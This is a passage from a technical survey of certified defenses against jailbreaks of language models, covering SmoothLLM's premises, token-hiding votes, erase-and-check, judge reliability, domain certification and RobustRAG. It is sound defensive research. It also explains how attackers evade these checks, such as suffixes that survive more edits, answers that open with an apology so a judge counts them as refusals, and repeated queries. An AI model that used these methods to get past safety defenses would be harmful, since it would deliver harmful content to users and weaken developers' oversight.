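Robey and colleagues start from the jailbreak instead and assume that it is fragile. Let $G$ be a harmful request and $S$ a suffix that makes the model comply with it. They call $S$ $k$-unstable if, for every altered suffix $S'$ of the same length,

$$\mathrm{JB}(\mathrm{LLM}([G; S'])) = 0 \iff d_H(S, S') \ge k,$$

where $d_H$ counts the positions at which the two suffixes differ. In other words, changing $k$ or more characters always breaks the jailbreak, and changing fewer never does.

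The rest is counting. Suppose the request has $m_G$ characters and the suffix $m_S$, and the defense picks $M$ characters to swap for random ones from an alphabet of $v$. The probability that one noisy copy breaks the jailbreak is

$$\alpha = \sum_{i \ge k} \frac{\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m_G}{M-i}}{\binom{m_S+m_G}{M}} \; \sum_{\ell=k}^{i} \binom{i}{\ell}\,\frac{(v-1)^{\ell}}{v^{i}}.$$

The first fraction is the chance that exactly $i$ of the $M$ swaps land in the suffix. The inner sum is the chance that at least $k$ of those swaps really change the character, since the random replacement is sometimes the same as the original. (Robey and colleagues print $\binom{M}{i}$ where $\binom{m_S}{i}$ belongs. For their average Llama 2 prompt with 10% swaps, the misprinted chances would add up to about 0.00002 instead of 1. Their charts show high success probabilities, so they presumably computed them with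 the correct formula.)

The defense succeeds if the jailbreak fails on at least half of the $N$ copies. SmoothLLM's vote formula calculates this probability from $\alpha$, the probability that the jailbreak fails on a single copy. For $N = 11$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the defense succeeds with probability 98.8%.

The result depends heavily on $k$. In Robey and colleagues' average prompt for Llama 2, about nine of the 16 swaps land in the suffix. $\alpha$ is then about 0.99 if $k = 5$, about 0.78 if $k = 8$, and below 0.1 if $k = 12$, in which case the jailbreak almost always gets past the vote.

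The premise has a more basic problem, because it covers every altered suffix of the same length, including ones that have nothing in common with $S$. Suppose an attacker runs GCG twice on the same request and finds two working suffixes of equal length that differ in 90 characters. The second counts as an altered version of the first that still works, so the first can't be $k$-unstable for any $k$ up to 90. GCG tests random batches of replacements, so finding two such suffixes shouldn't be hard. Taken literally, the premise is probably false for most requests that GCG can break. The defense needs only the much weaker condition that random edits rarely turn one working suffix into another.

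The proof also assumes, beyond what the definition states, that typos in the request make no difference. The definition leaves the request $G$ intact, but SmoothLLM edits the whole prompt, and the proof applies the definition to copies whose request has typos too. Vega and colleagues found that such typos sometimes turn a refusal into compliance, so the edits in a copy could break the suffix and the model could still give a harmful answer.

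Even if the premise held, the formula would not be a certificate in the sense of Cohen and colleagues' result, because it gives only the chance of stopping one given suffix whose $k$ is known. An attacker can search for suffixes that survive more edits, which means a larger $k$, and the proof sets no upper limit on $k$. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the SmoothLLM work, restates the proposition with the same premise.

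### A premise fitted to measurements

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, replace the all-or-nothing premise with a probability. They call a suffix $(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable if

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{JB}(\mathrm{LLM}(Q)) = 1 \;\big|\; d_H(S, S') \ge k\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $Q$ is a random noisy copy of the whole prompt and $S'$ is its suffix. Once at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed, the jailbreak must fail with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Because $Q$ includes the edited request, any effect of typos there counts toward $\varepsilon$. The existence of a second working suffix no longer matters either, since random edits almost never produce it.

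If $X$ is the number of edits that land in the suffix, the chance that one copy breaks the jailbreak is then at least

$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[X \ge k],$$

and the vote formula works as before. This bound gives no credit for copies with fewer than $k$ edits in the suffix, although many of those also fail. A tighter version adds their measured failure rates.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra took 500 harmful requests, made GCG and PAIR jailbreaks for Llama 2 and Vicuna, changed $i$ characters and measured how often the jailbreaks still worked. The success rate didn't drop to zero at any particular number of edits. It fell along a curve of the form

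$$\mathrm{ASR}(i) \approx a\,e^{-bi} + c.$$

This shape is what one would expect if a jailbreak depends on a few critical characters. If each edit independently hits one of them with probability $h$, the jailbreak survives $i$ edits with probability $(1-h)^i$, which is an exponential decay. The constant $c$ is the rate that remains however many characters change. For GCG on Llama 2, the fitted curves are $0.292\,e^{-0.376i} + 0.013$ for swaps and $0.165\,e^{-0.112i} + 0.043$ for patches, which gives these success rates:

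| Characters changed | Swaps | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 15% | 17% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 13% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 6.0% |

The decay rate for swaps corresponds to a 31% chance that any one edit changes a critical character, compared with 11% for patches. A patch covers neighboring characters, so it can miss all the critical ones. The curves are less reliable near zero, where they should agree because no characters have changed.

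PAIR's success rate decays more slowly and levels off at a higher value. Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe this difference in text and charts but don't report the fitted numbers. The formula is also harder to apply to PAIR, because PAIR's prompts have no separate suffix, so it isn't clear what $m_S$ should be.

They work through an example in which an organization wants Llama 2 to stop GCG attacks with at least 95% probability and sets $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The swap curve falls below 5% at six edits, so $k = 6$. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 swaps, the chance that at least six swaps land in the suffix is 97.8%, which makes $\alpha$ at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies, but two are enough for 99.5% by their formula, because a tie counts as a successful defense. With patches, the same $\varepsilon$ would require $k = 28$, which is more edits than a 24-character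 patch can make.

The definition and the measurements are seriously mismatched, because the definition concerns a single suffix while the curve averages over hundreds. Suppose that 95% of suffixes always fail after six edits and the other 5% always survive. The measured rate is 5%, and with ten copies the formula gives the defense a success rate above 99.99%. But the same 5% of suffixes would beat the vote every time, however many copies were used. The constant $c$ may come partly from such suffixes. It may also come partly from judge errors, since Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that the remaining rate varies with how the judge handles each model's answers. Running each suffix many times and reporting the spread of failure rates would show whether some suffixes consistently survive.

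The guarantee also holds only for attacks like the measured ones. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker can't see the random edits or adapt to the noisy copies within one run of the defense. An attacker can still revise the prompt between runs, as PAIR does, and the fitted curve may not apply to the revised prompts. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only 7-billion-parameter models and recommend fitting the curve again for each combination of model and attack.

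### Hiding tokens at random

The defense by Cheng and colleagues, which hides random tokens and takes a vote, is closer to the original method. Its proof starts from a measured vote share and makes no assumption about how fragile the attack is. The idea comes from *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019). In that paper, Levine and Feizi hid random pixels instead of adding noise to all of them. Their median certificate on ImageNet covered any change to 16 pixels, compared with one pixel for a concurrent method that used random noise.

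Suppose the user's text has $T$ tokens, of which each copy shows a random $s$, and an attacker replaces $r$ tokens. To compare the two prompts, use the same random choice of visible positions for both. The chance that all $r$ replaced tokens are hidden is

$$\rho = \binom{T-r}{s} \Big/ \binom{T}{s}.$$

In those copies the model reads exactly the same text as before, so its answer can't change. The answer can change only in the remaining copies, whose share is $1 - \rho$. If the model originally refused a share $p$ of all copies, it still refuses at least $p - (1-\rho)$. With only two possible outcomes, refusal keeps its majority if

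$$p > \tfrac{3}{2} - \rho.$$

Cheng and colleagues derive the same bound in their proof, written as a condition on the margin between the two vote shares: it must exceed $2(1-\rho)$. But their theorem and algorithm print a weaker condition, that the margin must exceed $1 - 2\rho$, which amounts to $p > 1 - \rho$. The proof ends by claiming that one follows from the other, and it doesn't. For a 20-token text with five tokens visible, the two conditions require:

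| Tokens replaced | $\rho$ | Vote share needed, proven bound | Vote share needed, printed condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | above 0.750 | any majority |
| 2 | 0.553 | above 0.947 | any majority |
| 3 | 0.399 | impossible | above 0.601 |

A counterexample shows that the printed condition is wrong. Suppose a certain token is visible in 25% of the copies, and the model refuses all of these. It also refuses another 35% of the copies, in which the token is hidden, for a total of 60%. If an attacker replaces the token with one that makes the model comply whenever it is visible, the model refuses only 35% of the copies, and the majority changes from refusal to compliance. Yet the printed condition certifies the prompt against even two replacements.

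The error matters a great deal for the reported results. The proven bound can't certify anything if $\rho$ is one half or less. For a single replaced token, $\rho$ is the share of hidden tokens, so the defense must hide more than half of the text to certify even one replacement. The last column below gives the most replacements that the proven bound could certify in a long prompt if every copy got a refusal:

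| Tokens visible | Median radius reported | Most that the proven bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens visible, but nothing can be certified at that setting. The setting that could certify up to six replacements hides 90% of the text, and the model then scores not far above chance on general knowledge.

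The reported radii don't seem to follow from the printed condition either. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence, so the largest share they could prove is 0.99993. With 70% of the tokens visible, the printed condition would then allow at most seven replacements, but they report a median radius of 8 in one table and an average of 14.6 for GCG prompts in another.

Cheng and colleagues say that the attacker may substitute, insert or delete tokens, but their proof compares the two prompts position by position and covers only substitutions. Inserting one token near the start shifts every later token, so nearly the whole prompt counts as changed. Adding a suffix makes the prompt longer, which the proof doesn't allow for. Even if the plain request is treated as ending in blank tokens that the suffix replaces, a 16-token request with a 20-token suffix gives a $\rho$ of at most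 $16/36 = 0.44$, reached when each copy shows a single token. So the bound can't certify refusal when a GCG suffix and the request it is attached to are of ordinary length, whatever share of the tokens the defense hides.

The bound is sound, but the proof does not support the reported radii. The defense may still work well in practice, but the evidence for that is the low measured attack success rates, not the proof.

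### The Disrupt-and-Rectify theorem

Lin and colleagues prove a theorem that applies to any defense with a majority vote, including SmoothLLM and Semantic Smoothing. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that one noisy copy ends in refusal. The vote refuses with probability at least $1 - f$ if

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{f}}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that the average of independent draws is far from its expected value. The probability that the share of refusals falls short of $\alpha$ by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2Nt^2}$. The vote can fail only if the shortfall exceeds $\alpha - 1/2$, so setting $t = \alpha - 1/2$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives the theorem.

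The bound is quite loose for the numbers of copies that these defenses use, although Lin and colleagues call it tight. For 11 copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, it guarantees an 86.2% chance of success, while the exact vote formula gives 98.8%. To guarantee 99% with ten copies, the bound requires an $\alpha$ of 0.98, although about 0.78 is enough. With two copies, the lightest setting Lin and colleagues tested, it can't guarantee more than 63% even if every copy gets a refusal. The exact formula needs the same two inputs and takes no longer to compute, so there is little reason to use the bound.

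The harder question is why $\alpha$ should be high. Lin and colleagues assume that it grows at least in proportion to the share $q$ of the prompt that the defense edits:

$$\alpha(q) \ge \alpha(0) + Lq.$$

With $\alpha(0) = 0$, meaning that the unedited jailbreak always works, the defense then needs

$$q \ge \frac{1}{2L}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{1}{f}}\right).$$

$L$ is called a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum rate of change, and this argument needs a minimum. Suppose that each additional percentage point of edits makes at least eight more copies in a hundred end in refusal, so $L = 8$. Editing 11% of the prompt is then enough for a 95% guarantee with ten copies. If a role-play is ten times less sensitive to edits, the formula gives 111%, which is impossible. The theorem therefore provides a strong guarantee for fragile suffixes and little or no guarantee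 for persuasive prompts.

Lin and colleagues use the same formula to explain why repairing the damaged copies helps. They argue that a repair changes the text further, so the defense needs fewer random edits to reach a given total, which amounts to a larger $L$. This argument treats a fluent rewording as equivalent to random damage. It plausibly explains their results on GCG, where the repair lowered attack success, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

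### Erase-and-check

The guarantee most directly relevant to suffix attacks uses no noise. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure built around a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. In its simplest form, the procedure runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the procedure flags the prompt.

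If an attacker appends at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure flags the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags the original.

This guarantee holds for every suffix of up to $d$ tokens, however the attacker found it, and even if the attacker knows how the defense works. If the filter is random, the chance of flagging the attacked prompt is at least the chance of flagging the plain request. Researchers can therefore measure the guarantee on plain harmful requests, without running any attacks. When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, it flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests.

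The filter gives no such protection by itself. Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack DistilBERT directly, and with 20 added tokens every harmful prompt got past it. The full procedure, using the same filter, is guaranteed to catch all 120 requests with any 20-token suffix.

They also compared this rule, under which one flagged version is enough, with a majority vote over the same shortened prompts. With $d = 20$ there are 21 versions, and a suffix of 11 tokens leaves some of its text in 11 of them. In the worst case the filter passes all 11, and the suffix wins the vote. A majority vote can therefore certify at most $d/2 = 10$ tokens, compared with 20 for the original rule. It would usually certify fewer than 10, because the filter would have to flag nearly all the remaining versions, which are requests with several words missing.

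However, a single false alarm is also enough to reject a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, independently each time, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues' filters passed at least 97% of harmless prompts with up to 30 tokens erased. They told Llama 2 to label unclear or incomplete texts as not harmful, and trained DistilBERT on fragments of safe prompts. But their harmless prompts were simple requests, such as describing the life of Marie Curie, that hardly resemble harmful ones. That may be why harmless prompts appeared to be rejected much more often in Lin and colleagues' instruction test.

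Stronger versions of the guarantee let the attacker add tokens elsewhere, but the number of checks grows quickly. These counts are for a 36-token prompt and up to 20 added tokens:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 55 billion |

For tokens scattered through the prompt, DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt to cover only six tokens. For suffixes, Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught more than 90% of the GCG prompts, probably because the filter often recognizes a request with a few tokens too many or too few. But the random sample can miss the one version that is identical to the original request, so the guarantee no longer holds.

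All versions of the guarantee require the original request to be intact somewhere in the prompt. They cover a GCG suffix and the random strings that Vega and colleagues inserted, as long as these are short enough. They don't cover typos that replace characters of the request, since erasing can't restore the original spelling. They also don't cover a role-play that rewords the request, unless the filter recognizes the new wording as harmful.

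### The guarantees side by side

The table uses the proven bound for hidden tokens, not the printed one.

| Method | What the proof establishes | Changes it covers | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | The vote keeps its label | Every change shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ | The label wins a share of at least $p$ under Gaussian noise |
| SmoothLLM, original | The chance that the vote stops a jailbreak | One given suffix | $k$ or more changed characters always break the suffix, fewer never do, and typos in the request don't matter |
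| SmoothLLM, revised | A minimum for that chance | One given suffix, with an attacker who can't adapt within a run | After $k$ or more changes, that suffix works on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of copies |
| Hidden tokens | The vote keeps its label | Any replacement of up to $r$ tokens, but no insertions | The label wins a share above $3/2 - \rho$ |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing | A minimum chance that the vote refuses | One given prompt | Independent copies, each refused with a high enough probability $\alpha$, which grows steadily with the share of text edited |
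| Erase-and-check | The procedure flags the prompt | Any addition of up to $d$ tokens in the places it checks | The filter flags the plain request, which stays intact |

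## Whether a certificate for a vote covers a written refusal

The proofs for randomized smoothing and hidden tokens concern a classifier that outputs one of a few labels, whereas a chatbot refuses by writing text. A judge can connect the two. If it labels each answer "refused" or "complied", the model and the judge together form a function from prompts to two labels:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{judge}(\mathrm{LLM}(x)) \in \{\text{refused},\ \text{complied}\}.$$

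The smoothing proof doesn't depend on how a classifier works inside, so it doesn't matter that the model takes hundreds of steps to write each answer. Random sampling doesn't matter either, because the share $p$ of noisy copies that end in refusal can include that randomness. Cheng and colleagues set up their defense this way, with refusal as one class and compliance as the other. *CluCERT* (2025), a certification method for text classifiers, likewise aims to guarantee that the prediction stays the same for every text that differs from the original in at most $d$ tokens. The SmoothLLM proposition in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also counts the judge's labels, not the answers themselves.

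This argument correctly shows that if refusal wins a large enough share of the noisy copies, "refused" is the majority label for every prompt within the radius. But a developer wants the chatbot not to write harmful text, and a stable majority label falls short of that goal in five ways.

### The judge's label and the user's text

If a judge labeled every answer "refused", the vote across noisy copies would be unanimous. Every prompt would then get the largest certified radius that the number of copies allows, whatever the model had written.

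Some real judges come close to this. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judges label the same 900 answers to jailbreaks as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B labeled none of them as compliance, while the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled 128 as compliance. Llama labeled 96 of those 128 as evasion and 32 as refusal. The two judges still agreed on 78% of the answers because most were clear refusals. The reference judge probably missed some compliance too, since people who labeled a sample found about twice as much.

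Small judges did especially badly on harmful answers written as stories or historical accounts. Of the 128 compliant answers, 63 came from jailbreaks that put the request in the past tense, and Llama detected none of those 63. A certificate that relies on such a judge would therefore be least reliable against semantic attacks.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that a dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of successful jailbreaks, while three general language models caught between 6% and 65%. To see what this does to a certificate, suppose that a model complies on 60% of the noisy copies of a request, and that the judge never mistakes a refusal for compliance:

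| Compliant answers the judge catches | Copies labeled "refused" | Certified decision | Harmful share of answers labeled "refused" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.4% | 41.6% | Compliance | 4% |
| 65% | 61.0% | Refusal, up to $0.28\sigma$ | 34% |
| 6% | 96.4% | Refusal, up to $1.80\sigma$ | 59% |

The worst judge gives the largest certified radius for refusal. In the last row, SmoothLLM would return a harmful answer 59% of the time even though the certificate of refusal is valid.

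False alarms are less of a problem for the guarantee, because they lower the measured share of refusals, which shrinks the radius but doesn't make the certificate wrong. Most of the errors in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are false alarms.

An attacker can also cause misses on purpose. Gao added innocent framing around the unchanged harmful text of answers, which flipped the language-model judges' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. A single refusal sentence at the start accounted for much of the effect. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the writing style could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. So if a jailbreak tells the model to apologize first and then answer, the vote may count the harmful answers as refusals.

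Even a careful judge needs a rule for answers that neither refuse nor comply. For example, a model asked in a jailbreak how to steal card data may instead explain how to protect it. Bin Safi found that counting such replies as evasion instead of refusal raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points on the same answers. Two developers using different rules could therefore measure different values of $p$, and certify different radii, for the same model.

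In some defenses, the user gets text that the judge never evaluated. When the vote favors compliance, Lin and colleagues' system generates a new answer to the original prompt, and the vote doesn't cover that answer.

### A stable majority can be a harmful one

Even with a perfect judge, the certificate depends on how often the model refuses noisy copies of a plain harmful request. If it refuses 95% of them, the certified radius under Gaussian noise is $1.64\sigma$. At 60%, the radius is only $0.25\sigma$. Below 50%, the model complies with most of the copies, and the same formula certifies compliance for the plain request and everything near it.

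Stronger noise raises $\sigma$ but usually lowers $p$, and the radius depends on both:

$$R(\sigma) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(p(\sigma)\big).$$

If a model refuses 95% of the noisy copies, doubling the noise enlarges the certified radius only when the model still refuses more than about 79% of them. If the refusal rate falls to 70%, the radius shrinks by more than a third.

The refusal rate also has to be high for each request separately, so an average rate from a noise experiment is a poor basis for a certificate. Suppose a model refuses 90% of noisy copies on average, but refuses 100% of the copies for five sixths of requests and only 40% for the rest. The remaining sixth of requests would then get a certificate of compliance.

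In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) distinguish stability, which means that an attacker can't change the output, from validity, which means that an attacker can't bring about a harmful output. They compare an answer that begins "You should clean the surface" and recommends bleach and water with one that begins "To sanitize the counter-top" and recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas. The change in the first word violates stability but does no harm, while the ammonia violates validity. A certified vote establishes that the label is stable. It also establishes validity if the original label is "refused" and the judge is right about it.

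### Distance in edits and distance in meaning

Certificates for text usually measure an attack by the number of tokens it changes, which has little to do with how much the meaning changes. Even the smallest useful radius around a harmful request can therefore contain harmless ones. If a system provably refuses "How do I kill a person?" and every version with one word replaced, it must also refuse "How do I kill a process?", a routine question about computers.

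Role-plays keep the harmful meaning but lie far outside any realistic radius. The semantic jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected averaged about 400 tokens, while the hidden-token proof covers at most a handful of replacements. A radius large enough to reach a 400-token role-play from a one-line request would also reach most harmless prompts of that length, so the system would have to refuse those too.

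For noise on embeddings, the radius limits the total length of the shift, and it is also very small compared with a change of words. An embedding in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so Gaussian noise moves it by about $\sqrt{4096}\,\sigma = 64\sigma$. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all end in refusal, the largest radius one can prove at 99.9% confidence is $3.8\sigma$.

Suppose an attacker replaces one token, and the old and new embeddings both have length $\ell$ and are at right angles. They are then $\sqrt2\,\ell$ apart, so for the certificate to cover the replacement, $\sigma$ must be at least $\sqrt2\,\ell/3.8 \approx 0.37\,\ell$. The noise on each token would be about 24 times as long as the embedding, and the model could recover almost nothing from the input. Replacements with similar embeddings would need less noise, but an attacker isn't limited to those.

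RESTA's directional noise can't certify even one replaced token, although it worked best in the tests by Hase and colleagues. It only stretches or shrinks each embedding, so the noisy copies of two different tokens normally lie on two different lines. The smoothing proof relies on overlap between the noise around the old and new inputs. There is none here, so the certified radius for replacing a token is zero.

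### Voting on each token

RESTA votes on tokens, so a guarantee for the whole answer would have to combine many votes. Suppose that an attack leaves each vote unchanged with probability 99.9% and that the steps are independent. A 200-token answer then stays the same with probability

$$0.999^{200} \approx 82\%.$$

The steps aren't independent, however, because the model reads every token it has already written. Ghitu and Wicker point out that a certificate for one token assumes all earlier tokens stay the same. If an attacker changes the third token, the certificates for all later tokens no longer apply.

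A chain of certificates, one for each token, can get around this. If the first token can't change, the model writes the second after the same opening as before, so the second token's certificate applies, and so on. The whole text is then stable up to the smallest radius of any token in it. The argument is sound, but a single token with a very small radius makes the guarantee for the whole text nearly useless.

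Ghitu and Wicker measured how many tokens such chains cover when an attacker corrupts training data. They split a set of human preference judgments into 20 parts, trained a model on each part and had the models vote on every token. A standard certificate covered, on average, about the first six tokens of an answer with one corrupted example and half a token or less with nine. A better voting rule raised these averages to about eight tokens and one token, respectively.

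Refusal doesn't need such strict stability, since an answer can open with either "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" and still be a refusal. But a vote on tokens counts the two openings separately. If 40% of the copies open with one and 35% with the other, the lead is only 5 percentage points, even though 75% of the copies refuse.

After the first 20 tokens, RESTA also has the model continue from the original prompt, with any jailbreak still in it. Even a certified refusal in those tokens wouldn't prove that the rest of the answer is harmless, because a jailbreak can be designed to make the model comply after an apology.

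### One query and many

A smoothing certificate describes the majority over all possible noisy copies of a prompt, while a deployed system votes over about ten. Within the certified radius, the proof guarantees only that the model refuses on more than half of all possible copies. If the model refuses a request on 95% of copies, an attack half as large as the radius lowers this to 79% in the worst case, and one at 90% of the radius lowers it to 57%. A vote over 11 copies would then result in compliance 1.3% and 33% of the time, respectively. The certificate would still be valid, but an attacker who kept sending the same prompt would probably succeed before long.

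The guarantees for SmoothLLM also apply to only one query at a time. In their worked example, Kumarappan and Mehrotra aim for a 95% chance of stopping an attack. If a defense only just meets that target, an attacker who makes 14 independent tries has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Declining to answer after a close vote helps block attacks. The procedure by Cheng and colleagues abstains unless the lead is statistically clear. With ten copies and their confidence level of 99.9%, it would answer only if all ten copies complied. An attack at the edge of the radius would then succeed about 0.1% of the time, which gives an attacker about a 9% chance of at least one success in 100 queries. However, if the model needlessly refuses 5% of the noisy copies of a harmless question, the system would leave that question unanswered 40% of the time.

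### Certifying the decision before the model writes

Several of these problems go away if the certified decision comes before the answer. A developer can run erase-and-check on each prompt before it reaches the chatbot and send a fixed refusal text whenever the procedure flags one. The model doesn't write the refusal, and no judge has to interpret it. If the filter is deterministic, the same prompt always gets the same decision, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. If the filter flags a request without a suffix, the user is guaranteed to receive the same refusal text when any suffix up to the stated length is added.

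This is the best reply to the objections, and it doesn't depend on noise. However, it works only if the filter recognizes the plain request and the attacker leaves that request intact. A filter can also miss some harmful content. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a mathematical check of three classifiers for toxic text, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The check defines box-shaped regions that stand for harmful content and determines whether the classifier flags every point in them. In every configuration tested, it found a point that the classifier would not flag, so none of the three met the standard. This is weaker evidence than a working jailbreak, because such a point may not correspond to a prompt that anyone could type.

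Training on noisy prompts can also help by raising the share of noisy copies that the model refuses. Under Gaussian noise, raising that share from 60% to 95% makes the certified radius 6.5 times as large. When the noise hides tokens instead, even unanimous refusal certifies nothing if half or more of the text stays visible. Training could also raise the share to 100% by making the model refuse everything, so a certified radius means little without a measure of how often the same system answers harmless questions.

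A guarantee can also cover a distribution of requests instead of a single request. Kumar and colleagues give theirs as a lower limit on the average detection rate under attack. Their smaller filter detected all 120 test requests, which implies a rate of at least 97.5%, at 95% confidence, for requests drawn in the same way. This kind of guarantee suits a developer who wants to know how a defense performs overall, but attackers don't choose requests at random. The Llama 2 filter missed about 42 of 520 requests, and the guarantee doesn't protect a developer against an attacker who sends one of those.

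### Bounding the probability of a forbidden text

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, put the guarantee on the output itself. They consider chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions, and limit how likely the system is to write a given off-topic text $y$:

$$M(y \mid x) \le \varepsilon_y \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

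The bound has no radius. It covers suffixes, role-plays and every other prompt, whether or not anyone has thought of it yet.

Their method, VALID, uses a second, much smaller language model that they train only on on-topic text. This guide model never sees the prompt, so a jailbreak can't influence it directly. The main model $L$ proposes an answer $y$ of $N_y$ tokens. The system accepts it if $L$ doesn't give it a much higher probability than the guide $G$ does:

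$$\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)} \le 2^{kN_y}.$$

If the answer fails the test, the main model tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then the system declines. An accepted text has probability at most $2^{kN_y}G(y)$ on each try, so over all tries

$$M(y\mid x) \le T\cdot 2^{kN_y}\cdot G(y).$$

A jailbreak can make the main model almost certain to write a forbidden text, but this raises the ratio and leads to rejection. The table shows this for two ten-token answers. The probabilities per token come from Emde and colleagues' illustration, while $k = 2$ (a maximum ratio of 4 per token) and $T = 1$ are chosen for this example.

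| | On-topic answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per token, main model | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability per token, guide | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ratio per token | 2 | 10 |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |
| Upper bound for any prompt | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion |

In the medical test, the main model was Llama 3 8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. Emde and colleagues forbade questions and answers on other topics, such as geography. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ for each forbidden text, the system wrongly rejected 15% of on-topic samples, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$, the score fell to 47.7%.

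The bound's main weakness is that it applies to only one text at a time. A harmful answer can be worded in an enormous number of ways, and the chance of getting any of them is the sum of their individual probabilities. Emde and colleagues say they can't compute this sum, so they use the largest bound among a finite sample of forbidden texts instead.

This matters for their example of a service that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response per year. They recommend $\varepsilon \approx 10^{-9}$. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so any one forbidden text is expected to appear at most about 0.3 times a year. For a set of 1,000 forbidden texts, the same certificate allows up to about 315 expected appearances a year, though the true number may be far lower.

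Because the guide doesn't see the prompt, it gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is about tax returns, where the answer is sensible, or showers, where it is a bad one. The small guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so Emde and colleagues describe the method as "shushing" a model rather than aligning it. The method suits a medical or customer-service bot much better than a general assistant, whose guide would have to be trained on chemistry, security and fiction, and would then probably give many harmful answers fairly high probability.

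### Listing every answer an attacker can cause

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method to get a guarantee on text. It studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages, for example on the web, and gives them to the model along with the question. An attacker who plants a false passage can change the answer. The paper's defense, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately, so one bad passage can corrupt only one of those answers.

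One version combines these answers through keywords. Suppose there are ten passages, one of them malicious, and a keyword must appear in at least two answers to count. A word that appears in two or more of the nine honest answers is always kept, and a word that appears in none of them is always dropped, because the malicious passage can add it to only one answer. The attacker can therefore only decide whether to keep words that appear in exactly one honest answer. The certification software tries every combination of these words and has the model write a final answer for each. These are all the answers the attacker can cause, and the worst quality score among them is the guarantee. If more than 15 words are in doubt, there are too many combinations to try, and the software certifies nothing.

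Another version adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate passages. If the leading token is far enough ahead, one malicious passage can't overturn it. If the lead is moderate, the attacker can choose between that token and the one the model would write without any passages. The software follows both branches to the end, so a token-by-token method can yield a guarantee for a whole answer, but ten forks can produce up to 1,024 answers. When there were too many branches, Xiang and colleagues sometimes scored a random 100 of the answers, so those figures are estimates rather than proofs.

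RobustRAG, using Mistral 7B, guaranteed a correct answer to 38% of questions in a news quiz when one of ten passages was malicious. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, and the undefended system answered 69%. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method for the same problem, combines the embeddings of several random groups of passages.

RobustRAG's proof works because the attacker controls only one passage and not the question. A jailbreak is in the user's prompt, which the model reads alongside every passage, so separating the passages wouldn't limit its effect. RobustRAG does offer a better way to use a judge. A language model still scores the quality of long answers, but the list of possible answers is finite and doesn't depend on the judge, so people could read the whole list if they distrusted the scores.

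### What a certificate for refusal would have to state

A certificate for written refusal has to specify the requests it covers, the changes an attacker may make, the texts that count as harmful and the chance of failure per query. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a distribution of harmful requests, $B(P)$ the set of altered versions of a request $P$, and $F$ the set of harmful outputs. A complete statement could take this form:

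$$\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\Big[\Pr(\text{output}\in F \mid P') \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } P'\in B(P)\Big] \ge 1-\beta.$$

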